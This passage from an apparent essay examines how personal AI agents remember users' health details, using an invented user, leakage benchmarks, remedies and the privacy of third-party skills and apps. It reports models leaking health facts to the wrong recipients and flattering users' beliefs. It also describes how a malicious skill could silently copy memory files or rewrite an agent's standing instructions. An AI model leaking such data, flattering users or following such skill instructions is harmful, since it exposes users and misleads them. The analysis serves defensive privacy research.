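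Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, call the proposal an important contribution but doubt that it would solve the problem. A company can simply claim that its methods are accurate, and has every reason to, because admitting otherwise would suggest that it was already breaking its duty to keep accurate data. It could repeat the claim when a user challenged an inference. Häuselmann and Custers would instead reverse the burden of proof. Once someone contests an automated inference, the company would have to correct it as requested or stop using it, unless it could show that its own interests prevail.

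Jef Ausloos, Michael Veale and René Mahieu suggest that when a company has good reasons to disagree with a person's correction, it should keep both versions side by side. Häuselmann and Custers reply that nobody knows what the company must then do with the person's version. Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove argue that an unverifiable prediction isn't inaccurate, so it should be judged on whether it is fair and avoids unwarranted harm. Häuselmann and Custers answer that the accuracy an inference needs depends on its purpose. An inference used to decide on a loan needs to be more accurate than one used to recommend a film.

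Disputes over a personal agent's memory should be easier to settle than disputes over credit scores. A lender cannot let applicants set their own scores, but an agent that works for Ana has no comparable reason to insist that she has low energy on Mondays. Häuselmann and Custers point out that only the person who has an emotion can verify it, and the same is largely true of energy. If Ana says her Mondays are fine, the agent should delete that inference.

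Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, makes the more basic objection that anyone who obtained information legitimately may draw any inference from it without violating a right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys do not work properly, which Smith did not know he was revealing. Mainz reasons that the conclusion is legitimate because each step was. If it were not, people could violate each other's rights merely by thinking. He applies the same principle to inferences made by a computer.

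One can accept this principle and still want entry (d) deleted. Mainz assumes that the inference is correct, but the guess about Ana is probably wrong. He also concedes that if Tom had asked about the dialysis knowing what it would reveal, and knowing that Smith did not realize this, he might have obtained the information by deception. A company that knows what skin temperature can reveal and invites an unsuspecting user to connect her ring comes close to doing the same. The principle also covers only drawing a conclusion, so writing it down where others may find it needs its own justification.

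### Six tests

These arguments suggest six questions to ask about any entry. None of the authors combines them in this way, so the list is a synthesis:

- Did the user state it, did a device measure it, or did the system infer it?
- Is it accurate enough for what the agent will do with it?
- Would the user get worse or more dangerous advice without it?
- What could happen if an employer, an insurer, a partner or a thief saw it?
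- How soon will it stop being true?
- Would the user be surprised to find it in memory?

If a user would be surprised that an agent kept an entry, that is evidence against keeping it, but a lack of surprise doesn't justify keeping it. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, so many would probably object to an agent that kept intimate details without asking. Even if users came to expect this, that would not make it right. Wachter and Mittelstadt warn that a practice can become normal without becoming justifiable.

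A severe possible harm can outweigh several points in an entry's favor, so the answers also do not add up to a score. Wachter and Mittelstadt similarly require that the harm an inference may do be proportionate to its benefit, and they would not leave that assessment to the company alone.

### Ana's six entries

The outcomes below are judgments based on the six tests. The last column shows which of the positions would lead to a different result.

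| Entry | What the tests show | Outcome | Where the positions disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Takes thyroid medicine | She stated it, it changes slowly, and forgetting it could harm her | Keep | Sealed mode would confine it to health conversations |
| (b) Sleeps 5 h 50 min a night | Useful and fairly accurate, but out of date within weeks | Recompute when needed | A strict stated-only rule would require her to confirm it |
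| (c) Low energy on Mondays | A weak guess of modest use that only she can verify, and a risk at work | Ask first | An agent that keeps much would save it without asking |
| (d) May be pregnant | Probably wrong, soon out of date, unexpected and potentially very harmful | Do not store | An agent that keeps much would save it because it could affect her treatment |
| (e) Runs alone by the river at 6:30 | She stated it and it helps with planning, but it shows where to find her alone | Keep with an expiry date, shortened to "busy 6:30 to 7:15" | A stated-only rule would keep the whole sentence |
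| (f) Asked about chest pain | Perhaps about someone else, and rarely useful later, but occasionally important | Ask first | *DyadMem*'s rule would not record a symptom, while an agent that keeps much would |

The agent can often keep the useful part of an entry and drop the dangerous part. To avoid booking a call during Ana's run, it needs the time but not the route. If she later wants it to alert a friend when she isn't back by 7:30, it will need the route too, and she can decide then whether that is worth the risk.

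For entry (c), the agent can ask which days suit Ana for demanding work, then save her answer as a preference and discard the guess.

### When should an entry expire?

Some memory systems imitate human forgetting. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one called MemoryBank, in which important and often-used memories grow stronger while neglected ones fade. A simple formula for fading is

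R = e^(−t/S),

where R is the strength of the memory, t the number of days since the agent last used it, and S a measure of how durable it is. Suppose, for illustration, that S is 30 days for every entry. If the agent uses its guess about Mondays every week, the guess never falls below e^(−7/30), or about 0.79. If the subject of Ana's medicine does not come up for six months, that entry falls to e^(−180/30), or about 0.002. The agent would keep the guess and lose the medicine, unless it rated the medicine as far more important. How often an agent uses an entry is a poor guide to whether the entry is still true.

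It makes more sense to set expiry dates by how quickly the facts change. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite a Council of Europe recommendation that organizations reevaluate their data and statistical inferences "periodically and within a reasonable time", which doesn't specify a period. Ana's agent might keep the entry about her medicine for a year and the one about her run for three months, since her routine may change with the seasons. After a year, the agent should ask whether she still takes the medicine rather than silently delete the entry. It can let the entry about the run expire without asking, because the worst likely result is a badly timed appointment.

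An agent should extend an entry's expiry date only when it has new evidence for the entry. If Ana thanks the agent for a light Monday, she has not confirmed anything about her energy. When an entry expires, the conclusions drawn from it should expire too, but this is difficult once memory synthesis has blended many conversations into one summary.

Copies of an inference may remain elsewhere after it expires in the agent's memory. Christakis found that, as of February 2026, Google kept Gemini chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, even when the user deleted her activity. Anthropic kept conversations for up to two years if its safety systems had flagged them.

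### A symptom that matters later

Suppose Ana tells the agent in September that she gets out of breath on the stairs. A doctor would want to know about any chest pain in March, and she may have forgotten it. This is the best reason to keep entry (f), though nobody seems to have measured how often an old question like hers matters. An agent that saved every symptom its user asked about would also build up a long and alarming list, and some of the symptoms would be those of parents, friends or television characters.

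The agent can do the most good in March by explaining when chest pain needs urgent care. It can then ask whether the pain is Ana's own and whether she wants a dated note of it. If she says yes, the agent has a stated entry that it might keep for a year. If she ignores the question, nothing goes into memory, but the conversation stays in her chat history unless she deletes it. The agent could search that history in September, when her breathlessness makes it relevant. It could also ask, as a doctor would, whether she has had any chest pain this year.

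### A warning sign the user has not noticed

Even if the agent does not store entry (d), it still has to decide whether to tell Ana. A correct warning could help her, because pregnancy often changes how much thyroid medicine a woman needs. A false one could frighten her, and someone else could see either warning on a screen.

Let p be the probability that the warning is correct, B the benefit of a correct warning and C the cost of a false one. Speaking up is worthwhile on average if

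p × B > (1 − p) × C.

The benefit would have to be more than 0.73 / 0.27 ≈ 2.7 times the harm at the illustrative probability of 27%. It would easily be that large for some women but not for others. A much lower probability could justify a warning about signs of a dangerous heart rhythm because the benefit is so large.

The agent should weigh storing the guess separately from telling Ana about it. Once she has heard the warning, storing the guess has little benefit, but it would do as much harm as before if someone else read it. The agent can therefore tell her and then delete the guess, keeping only the date and the readings it mentioned so that it doesn't repeat itself.

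One cautious option is to report only what the ring measured. The agent could tell her that her resting heart rate and skin temperature have been higher than usual for two weeks. It could add that the cause could be an infection, her thyroid dose or several other things, and that she may want to ask her doctor. This is true whether or not she is pregnant, but it may be too vague to prompt her to take a pregnancy test.

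It would be better for the agent to ask Ana, when she connects the ring, which signs she wants to hear about, including signs of pregnancy. Some people would rather not know, and some live with a partner who must not find out first. If the agent waits until it sees signs of a possible pregnancy, asking whether she wants to hear about them tells her that it has seen them.

### Facts about another person's body

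Suppose Ana tells her agent that her partner has Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, and asks for dinners he can eat. The entry "partner has Crohn's disease" does well on most of the six tests, since she stated it and it is accurate, useful and unlikely to change. But exposure would harm him rather than Ana, and he has not agreed to the agent keeping it. Ana can confirm that the entry is true, but she cannot consent for him, and he cannot see or delete it. A rule of keeping whatever the user states does not protect him.

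A reasonable compromise is to keep what Ana's task requires, such as a list of ingredients to avoid on weeknights, without his name or diagnosis. If a user manages a father's medicines, a gap in the list could hurt him, so the agent should keep the name and dose of each for as long as the user looks after him, with his agreement if he is able to give it. If Ana's mother had breast cancer, that bears on Ana's own risk, and doctors routinely record it, so the agent can keep that one fact as part of Ana's history and leave out the rest of her mother's illness.

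An agent may also pick up facts that nobody meant to give it. Cox (2026), in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, describes spending Thanksgiving weekend wearing a watch with a test version of Siri Recap, which can use the microphone all day to summarize nearby speech. The feature summarized parts of a phone call in another room and a therapy session that Cox's partner was having, including specifics. According to Apple's documentation, Siri Recap prioritizes conversations the wearer is taking part in.

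An agent should not store a summary of a therapy session, however accurate it is. But software has to process the speech before it can recognize the session as therapy, so a rule about storage comes too late to keep the session private. The wearer would have to turn the microphone off beforehand.

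## Do agents reveal remembered health details where they do not belong?

An agent can have a good reason to remember a personal fact and still send it to someone who should not have it, which is called leakage. Ana's agent needs to consider her thyroid medicine when she asks about supplements, but the record of it may also be in the model's input when it writes to her landlord. Researchers measure leakage by giving a model the memories of an invented user, having it write messages on that user's behalf and checking what the messages reveal.

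### How CIMemories works

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind, built at Meta. The test uses ten invented adults. Software gave each one a name, age and address, and a language model then wrote facts about three events in the person's life, such as a promotion or a spouse's affair. These facts cover nine subjects, including health, mental health, finance and housing. Each profile has about 147 facts, or attributes, each written as a sentence in the stored memory about that person.

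The researchers also wrote 49 tasks, each with a purpose and a recipient, such as applying for a loan with a bank's loan officer or describing symptoms to emergency room staff. GPT-5 then judged whether sharing each attribute was necessary or inappropriate for each task. It judged each pair ten times in each of three roles, based on types of people from Alan Westin's privacy surveys: one who distrusts organizations, one who weighs drawbacks against benefits, and one who is mostly unconcerned. The researchers kept a label only if GPT-5's labels matched in all three roles, which left a typical task with about 7 necessary attributes and 84 inappropriate ones.

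The tested model received all of a person's memories along with one task and wrote the message. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then listed the attributes the message revealed. It counted an attribute only if the message stated its full value.

Mireshghallah and colleagues calculate two scores from these lists. Violation is the share of attributes that the model revealed in at least one task where it should have withheld them. Completeness is the share of necessary attributes that a message included, averaged over tasks. Both are needed, because a model that writes nothing would have no violations. Suppose, as an invented example, that Ana's agent writes two messages:

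| Attribute | Message to her doctor | Message to her landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid medicine | Necessary, revealed | Inappropriate, revealed |
| Sleep record | Necessary, left out | Inappropriate, left out |
| Salary | Inappropriate, revealed | Necessary, revealed |
| Running route | No label, left out | Inappropriate, left out |

Each of the four attributes is inappropriate to share in at least one message. The agent wrongly revealed two of them, the medicine and the salary, so violation is 50%. It gave the doctor one of two necessary attributes and the landlord the only necessary one, so completeness averages 75%.

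### What the 2025 models revealed

Each task was run five times. Violation ranged from 15% for GPT-4o to 69% for Qwen-3 32B, while completeness was between 44% and 59% for the eight models. GPT-4o leaked the least but also left out more necessary information than any other model. GPT-5 had a better balance, with 25% violation and 57% completeness.

Several of the published leaks concern health. In a message to a financial aid office, a model included an increase in the dose of blood pressure medicine and the date of the change. In a loan application to a bank, it included the applicant's weight loss from 102 to 85 kilograms.

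More often, the models chose the right subject but shared too much about it. When GPT-5 wrote to the financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial facts, but it also revealed 14% of the financial facts it should have withheld. Mireshghallah and colleagues call this a granularity failure. A rule such as "health data may go only to health professionals" would not be enough to prevent it. A physiotherapist treating Ana's knee is a health professional but does not need to see her question about chest pain.

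Violation also rose steadily as the researchers added task-inappropriate attributes to GPT-5's memory and kept the necessary ones the same, while completeness did not change. These results are a practical argument for storing less.

### How small risks add up

GPT-5 wrongly revealed 0.1% of attributes after a single task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% after five runs of each task.

The arithmetic is simple if the tasks are independent. If p is the chance that one message reveals a particular fact, the chance that at least one of n messages reveals it is

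1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an agent has a 1% chance of revealing a health detail where it doesn't belong in each task, the chance that it does so at least once in 40 tasks is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. Someone who had an agent write two messages a day would reach 40 tasks in under three weeks.

Some of the later tasks must have been considerably riskier than the first. If each task had carried the same independent 0.1% risk, GPT-5 would have revealed about 4% of the attributes after 40 tasks, less than half of what it did reveal.

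The repeated runs show that leaks depend partly on chance. If GPT-5 had leaked the same attributes in every run, the total would have stayed at 9.6%. If every attribute had been equally likely to leak in each run, the total would have reached about 40%. The actual figure of 25.1% suggests that some facts leak often and others only occasionally. Ana could therefore check one draft to her landlord, find no leaked health details, and still get some in the next draft.

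### Who decides what counts as a leak?

No person labeled the attributes in CIMemories. Mireshghallah and colleagues defend this by citing earlier findings that language models mostly agree with people about what is private or are more cautious, and they dropped the disputed cases. Still, GPT-5 supplied the labels and was also tested against them. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's objection to survey answers applies even more strongly here, because the answers came from a model imitating three types of survey respondents.

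In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 judgments from 599 annotators, who compared pairs of messages written by AI agents in invented situations and marked any leaks. Two annotators agreed about 78% of the time on whether a message contained a leak, so even a perfect set of labels would contradict many users' own judgments.

The team also compared models' labels for 60 messages with its own careful labels. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The annotators' majority labels scored 0.62. Four models working without human judgments averaged 0.45, though the best, GPT-5.5, reached 0.59. Sixty messages are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest model-made labels are usable for clear cases and less reliable for close ones.

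*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that a large part of the released CIMemories data has no labels, which makes results hard to reproduce. Labels exist for only about 90 of the 147 attributes in a typical task, so many of the unlabeled ones may be the disputed cases. Some memories also make sense only alongside others, as when one entry names a man and a later one calls him "he".

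### Do newer models leak less?

The models in CIMemories date from 2025 or earlier. Tamber and colleagues tested several models released in 2026 on 200 situations. In each, an agent had memories and search results from email, files and calendars. GPT-5.5 leaked in 23% of the situations, Claude Opus 4.7 in 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 41%. The researchers had kept only situations in which other models leaked, so these figures are not everyday rates. They also can't be compared directly with CIMemories, which counts attributes rather than messages.

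In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 emailed a logistics officer about extra food rations for refugee households. The officer needed names, family sizes and registration numbers. The email also included medical notes on malnutrition in those households.

More recent models name a user's condition less often, but their replies still reveal it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents routine jobs such as booking a hotel or ordering a group meal. Each user's memory contained records of one of ten sensitive attributes, six of them health conditions. The study counted only tasks that the agent could complete without accommodating the attribute. A second model then read the agent's reply and made up to three guesses about the writer.

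| Model | Named the attribute | Named it despite a privacy instruction | Reader guessed it | Reader guessed it despite the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 26.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 61.3% | 37.4% |

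The agents volunteered helpful requests that hinted at the user's condition. They asked for a small refrigerator for medication (diabetes), for pasteurized food and alcohol-free drinks (pregnancy), or for a quiet room with blackout curtains (insomnia). Tests that search only for the name of a condition would miss these requests. Longer reasoning before the reply did not reliably reduce the hints.

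The percentages probably overstate how often an ordinary recipient would work out a private attribute. Each case counts as a leak if any of five replies revealed the attribute, and the researchers told the second model to look for private attributes, which a hotel clerk has little reason to do. But they subtracted the correct guesses the model made when the memory contained no sensitive records, so the remaining correct guesses come from the memories. A colleague who knows the user may also guess better than a model that has read one message.

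For Ana, the hints matter most with entry (d), the guess that she may be pregnant. If her agent acts on that guess while arranging a team dinner, it might ask the restaurant for fully cooked food and no wine. Colleagues who see the order could conclude that she is pregnant, even though the guess is probably wrong and she doesn't know about it.

Removing a condition's name from memory does not solve this. Huang and colleagues deleted words such as "type 1 diabetes" from the records but kept details such as insulin. When GPT-6.1-Sol had the privacy instruction, the second model guessed the attribute from its replies about as often as before the deletion. Even a practical preference can reveal its cause, since "no caffeine after 3 PM" was one clue to insomnia.

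### Secrets that no single entry contains

Suppose Ana asks her agent in May to keep the morning of 14 June free for an appointment in Suite 4. Two weeks later, she forwards it the building's newsletter, which lists Suite 4 as the heart clinic. In June she asks the agent to tell her manager that she will be out that morning, and it writes that she has an appointment at the heart clinic. This is cross-session inference, in which a sensitive conclusion follows only from several sessions combined.

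In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) created a benchmark called MemJoin to test whether agents reveal remembered details where they do not belong. They started each of its 288 cases with a secret that links a person to a service, a place and a date, spread the supporting facts over four or five sessions, and added an ordinary task that did not require the secret. Medical care is the subject of 24 cases, half about arranging it and half about explaining an absence to a manager or colleague.

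Three models checked every case. None could find the link between person and service in any single session, and at least two had to recover the whole secret from the full history. When the researchers then broke one connection between sessions, no model could recover the secret.

Six memory systems processed the sessions in order and retrieved up to five records for the task. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, was instructed not to volunteer private facts and wrote the answer. The researchers repeated this three times and counted a case as a disclosure if at least two answers stated the service, place and date and linked them to the right person.

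Disclosure ranged from 5.9% of cases with the memory system LangMem to 13.9% with A-Mem. It was 22.9% when the model read all the original conversations, and zero when it had no history. The memory systems were safer than the full history partly because they lost or failed to retrieve information. In about 40% of trials, LangMem's records no longer contained all three facts. But memory could also make disclosure more likely. With A-Mem, the model disclosed 15 secrets it had not disclosed after reading the full history.

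Checking each entry as the agent saves it misses such secrets because no single entry reveals them. Ana's first entry contains a date and a room number, and the newsletter isn't about her. The software would have to predict which later record will connect the two.

Disclosure also depends on how easily a model can connect the records, so checking only whether they contain sensitive facts isn't enough. Yang and colleagues replaced the shared names and codes that connected the records, but left the service, place and date visible. Across 207 cases, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another system, MemGPT. A useful check would examine everything the agent has retrieved for a task, and then the draft.

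The study's main weakness is that its agents completed few tasks. Qwen3.5-9B completed only 14% to 20% with retrieved memories and 18% with the full history, although a leak could count as a failure because some tasks required the answer to leave out unrelated personal information. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with other open models of up to 31 billion parameters and found disclosures with every model and memory system, in 0.7% to 20.1% of cases. They did not have the strongest commercial models write the answers, and they used models rather than people to grade them. The results show that cross-session inference happens in ordinary tasks, but they are not a reliable estimate of how often a leading agent would do it.

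### Memories that intrude on unrelated answers

A memory can be out of place even if only the user sees the answer. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short lists of memories and a question. In 200 cases, some of the memories came from a part of the user's life unrelated to the question. For instance, Ana might ask for help with a job application and get a cover letter built around her poor sleep.

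In the median model, such a memory distorted at least one of three answers in 53% of cases. The rate ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for one version of Qwen3. The researchers had searched for cases likely to cause failures, so the rate should be lower in ordinary conversations. To confirm that the memories were responsible, they swapped in memories from other cases, and failures became 2 to 12 times rarer.

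Another 200 cases tested memory-induced sycophancy, in which the model agrees with what the user believes when she needs an objective answer. For example, if Ana's agent remembers that she trusts a herbal supplement more than her thyroid tablets, it might tell her what she hopes to hear when she asks how well such supplements work. The median failure rate was about 98%, and even GPT-5.2 failed in 59% of cases. Health questions had the lowest average failure rate of any subject, at 89%, but there were only 17 of them. Failures fell substantially when the researchers turned memory off, so memory increased a tendency the models already had.

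GPT-5.2's restraint also made it less useful when memories were relevant. In a further 100 such cases, it failed to use them properly 23% of the time, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.5. An agent that rarely mentions Ana's medicine in the wrong place may also fail to mention it when she asks about supplements.

### What reduces leakage, and at what cost?

The easiest remedy is to instruct the agent to share only what the recipient needs. On the CIMemories tasks, stricter instructions made GPT-5 reveal less overall, including less of what the recipient needed. Later results are more encouraging. In Tamber and colleagues' test, a privacy instruction reduced GPT-5.5's leaks from 23.3% to 14.5% of messages without making it omit needed facts more often. GPT-6.1-Sol still completed about 95% of Huang and colleagues' tasks under such an instruction. But the hints remained, and in Yang and colleagues'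 test a more detailed instruction barely changed A-Mem's disclosures.

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a module that makes the model examine each disclosure separately. The module first lists every piece of information the agent might pass on and describes each with the five parameters of contextual integrity. It then decides whether to allow or withhold each item, gives a reason, and applies any extra rules the user or developer has set. The agent writes its message using only the allowed items.

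Microsoft also tested PrivacyChecker with the model o3 and working tools such as Gmail. With two tools, the leak rate was 24.3% under an ordinary privacy instruction and 6.7% with PrivacyChecker. With three tools, the rates were 28.6% and 16.7%, so PrivacyChecker helped less on the more complicated work.

Memories can also be screened before the agent sees them. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested several memory systems with the model GPT-5.6-luna. Without any memory, the agent leaked something in 3% of tasks, but only 34% of its answers were helpful. When it received the stored history directly, it leaked in 69% of tasks and was helpful in 95%. In another test, a model screened the memories retrieved by the paper's own system, MilaMem, and passed on sensitive ones only when the task clearly needed them. With this screening, the share of answers that were both helpful and free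 of leaks rose from 31% to 46%.

Developers can also train the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Microsoft's researchers rewarded models for completing a task with appropriate information and penalized them for revealing anything else. They used only 700 invented examples, according to the abstract reprinted by security expert Bruce Schneier in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* in August 2026. Leaks fell by about a third in three of four models, with little change in helpfulness. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did not improve.

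That method scores an answer by searching for listed words and values, so it could miss a paraphrase. Tamber and colleagues instead used a model as the judge and gave it human annotators' comments on other answers to the same task. They trained three small open models with each method, and theirs produced more answers that neither leaked information nor omitted something important. The best of these models still had one fault or the other in about two-thirds of its answers. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used CIMemories to show that further training on harmless material can weaken a model's ability to tell necessary from inappropriate disclosures, so later training can undo such gains.

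The table compares the effects and costs of several remedies. The tests differ too much for comparisons between rows to mean anything.

| Remedy | Tested by, on | Leaks or intrusions | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy instruction | Tamber and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% → 22.8% | Messages omitting needed facts: 10.8% → 16.5% |
| PrivacyChecker | Microsoft, GPT-4o | 33.1% → 8.3% | No loss reported |
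| Training with listed values | Microsoft, Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% → 33.9% | Helpfulness out of 3: 2.37 → 2.30 |
| Training with human judgments | Tamber and colleagues, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 56.1% → 28.6% | Messages omitting needed facts: 53.4% → 51.2% |
| Model that screens memories | Goel and colleagues, MilaMem | 57.6% → 31.8% | Helpful answers: 74.9% → 70.1% |
| Strict filter for similarity to the question | Pulipaka and colleagues, average of several models | 50% → 0% | Failures to use relevant memories: 20% → 97% |
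| Masking personal details | Yang and colleagues, A-Mem | 13.9% → 0% | Tasks completed: 20.2% → 5.2% |
| Retrieving one record, not five | Yang and colleagues, A-Mem | 13.9% → 0% | Tasks completed: 20.1% → 13.2% |

Retrieving a single record looks better in Yang and colleagues' tests than it would in practice, because working out a secret there always takes several records and the tasks never require the secret. In practice, a question like Ana's about supplements might itself require several records, such as her medicine, an allergy and a recent blood test.

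Yang and colleagues also had a second model edit the finished answers, which almost eliminated disclosure without reducing the number of tasks completed. But the second model had information about what the agent was allowed to share in each task. A real agent would have to get this information from the user, from a rule or from its own judgment, and agents' judgment was unreliable in the tests. Limits enforced outside the model would not depend on that judgment.

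Huang and colleagues suggest involving the user when a helpful request might reveal something private. The agent should first try to meet the need without revealing the reason, for example by asking whether the hotel room has a refrigerator without mentioning medication. If the message could still reveal a condition, the agent should explain the risk and get approval before sending it. Ana would soon tire of approving every email, so her agent could ask only when a draft uses an entry about her body and the recipient is not her doctor.

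## Who can read the memory through third-party skills and connected apps?

Asking Ana before emailing her landlord protects her only from messages the agent itself sends. Add-ons, companies and other people can get at her six memory entries in other ways, and what they can obtain often differs from what she approved.

| Reader | What Ana approved | What the reader can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| A skill on her own machine | A breakfast planner, judging by its description | Any file her account can open, possibly including all six entries |
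| An app connected to a hosted agent | Use of the app under its own privacy policy | Whatever the agent puts in its request, which may include memories |
| A medical-records intermediary | The transfer of her records to the agent | The records it carries, and probably the agent's search terms |
| The company that runs the agent | Its terms and privacy notice | Everything it stores in a form it can read |
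| A person or agent that deals with hers | Often nothing specific | Whatever the agent will tell them |

### What does a skill inherit from the agent?

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard two months later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have adopted it. A skill is a folder with one required file, which contains plain-language instructions with a name and a short description at the top. The folder may also contain small programs called scripts.

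Suppose Ana hosts her own agent and downloads a breakfast-planning skill from a community marketplace. When the agent starts, it reads only the name and description of each skill. When she asks about breakfast, the model matches her request to the planner's description and loads the full instructions. If these tell it to run a script, the model receives the script's output but not its code, so it would not detect the script also copying her memory file to another computer.

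Many self-hosted agents run such scripts with all of the agent's own permissions. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "ambient authority", a security term meaning that a program can use all of its host's permissions without requesting each one. A script can read a plain-text memory like HiMe's as easily as Ana can edit it.

Li, Wu and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what a user approves and what a skill may do. Ana approves a description, and perhaps instructions if she reads them, but the skill can direct the agent to do anything the agent can do. Her approval covers all later sessions and still applies after the skill changes, so someone who takes over the skill author's account can turn a harmless planner into a harmful one without asking her again.

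The standard lets authors list the tools a skill needs, but it doesn't require agents to enforce the list. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, takes the list into account, but Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents ignores it. Skills may also be able to change files. Many agents load standing instructions from a text file at startup. A skill that edits this file can influence sessions in which nobody uses the skill, and deleting the skill would not undo the edit.

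What a skill can read depends heavily on where it runs. On the service developers use to build products with Claude, a skill runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the user's own files. In Claude Code, the same skill can run with the full privileges of the user's account. Claude Code now offers isolation too, but users have to turn it on. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that even then, nobody can tell whether the isolation is tight enough, because the skill doesn't have to state what access it needs.

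A sandbox keeps a skill's scripts away from Ana's files, but the model still receives the skill's instructions, and its input may also include her memories. The model could follow an instruction to include those memories in a request to an outside service.

OpenAI's first plugins, available in 2023 and 2024, were more restricted than skills. They ran on the developer's servers, could perform only the operations the developer had declared, and had to pass a review. Few developers adopted them, partly because writing one required programming. Anyone who can write instructions can write a skill, which made skills popular but also makes them hard to control.

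### What does a connected app receive?

A connected app in ChatGPT receives the information ChatGPT sends it, not access to the whole memory. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* lists relevant conversation content and, "when permitted", relevant existing memories, but does not explain what that permission consists of. The app may also receive the user's IP address, device information and approximate location, sometimes as rough coordinates or a postal code. If ChatGPT asked a meal-planning app for a breakfast "after her 6:30 run by the river", the developer could probably use the location to identify the river.

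OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* set rules for every add-on in the directory that ChatGPT shares with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Developers must verify their identity, publish a privacy policy and collect only the data the add-on needs. They may not request a user's chat history or precise location, or add fields "just in case". OpenAI also scans skills automatically. These rules are much stricter than those of the large community marketplaces, which do not require a security review.

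The guidelines ban protected health information outright. They also ban data that local law treats as sensitive, unless the add-on strictly needs it, the user has given valid consent and the developer has prominently disclosed the collection. In US law, "protected health information" generally means information held by health care providers, insurers and their contractors, so the outright ban may not cover Ana's ring readings. A developer can also make more data count as strictly needed by defining the add-on's function broadly.

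These rules mainly restrict what a developer may request. They do less to limit the unrequested data a model sends, and models often send too much. OpenAI can check which fields an add-on has before listing it, but it is far less able to see what the developer's server does with the data afterwards.

Even a search can reveal personal information to an app's developer. If ChatGPT searches a recipe app for "breakfasts compatible with thyroid medicine", the developer learns about the medicine. OpenAI has developers label tools as read-only if they retrieve information without changing anything, and ChatGPT's default permission setting, "Allow low-risk actions", presumably lets many such searches go ahead without asking the user.

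OpenAI has an extra check that may catch some of these disclosures. Before ChatGPT takes an action in another add-on that could reveal health information, such as sending a training plan to a running partner, safeguards check whether the sharing matches the user's request. OpenAI says ChatGPT may also ask for confirmation before some sensitive actions. It's unclear whether the check covers search terms or memories from ordinary chats rather than a connected health account.

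OpenAI used to control this access app by app. In January, an app that Ana already used elsewhere in ChatGPT needed her separate permission to connect to her health data and had to pass an additional security review. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported that since July, users have been able to combine connected health data with other apps in a conversation. That is more convenient, but Ana now depends on software to judge each action correctly.

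### Who carries the medical records?

Ana's hospital records reach ChatGPT through an intermediary, b.well, whose network covers more than 2.2 million health care providers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to connect data from health apps, medical records*. Claude can obtain records through another intermediary, HealthEx. When the connector launched, HLTH (2026) reported that users prove their identity to HealthEx with biometrics and a government ID, and choose which kinds of records Claude may see.

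Anthropic's *HealthEx* lists nine tools, including separate ones for medications, lab results and allergies. Claude can therefore look up Ana's medicines without retrieving her whole file. A connector can evidently add its own finer controls to the Model Context Protocol, which New America has criticized for offering either sweeping access or none.

An intermediary also learns something from the agent's requests. One of the nine tools searches a user's health data. If Claude used it to look for Ana's earlier episodes of chest pain, HealthEx would presumably receive the search term and so learn the subject of entry (f), even without seeing the rest of her memory.

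Anthropic warns users that it does not control which tools developers offer through connectors and cannot verify that the tools will work as intended or stay the same. Ana is left to judge a company she may never have heard of. Christakis doubts that users can meaningfully assess these layered arrangements, and notes that each intermediary is another place where a breach could occur. None of the five health products he compared had a published, detailed security architecture or independent verification.

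### What can the agent's own provider see?

The company that runs a hosted agent can access its memory without an add-on. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, allows vendors to process health data under OpenAI's instructions for purposes such as hosting, customer service and safety monitoring. OpenAI does not sell the data, but it may disclose it to meet a legal obligation, as part of a business transaction, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law.

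When the first version of the product launched in January, a privacy advocate named Crawford told The Record that OpenAI had not explained how it would handle law enforcement requests. He wanted to know whether it would simply hand over the data and whether it would inform the user. The November notice permits disclosures to meet legal obligations but contains no promise to inform the user.

Crawford was particularly concerned about reproductive health. In a place where the authorities investigate abortions, Ana could face questions if her agent recorded "may be pregnant" in April and nothing about a pregnancy in June, even if she had never been pregnant.

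Self-hosting closes this route only if the model also runs at home.
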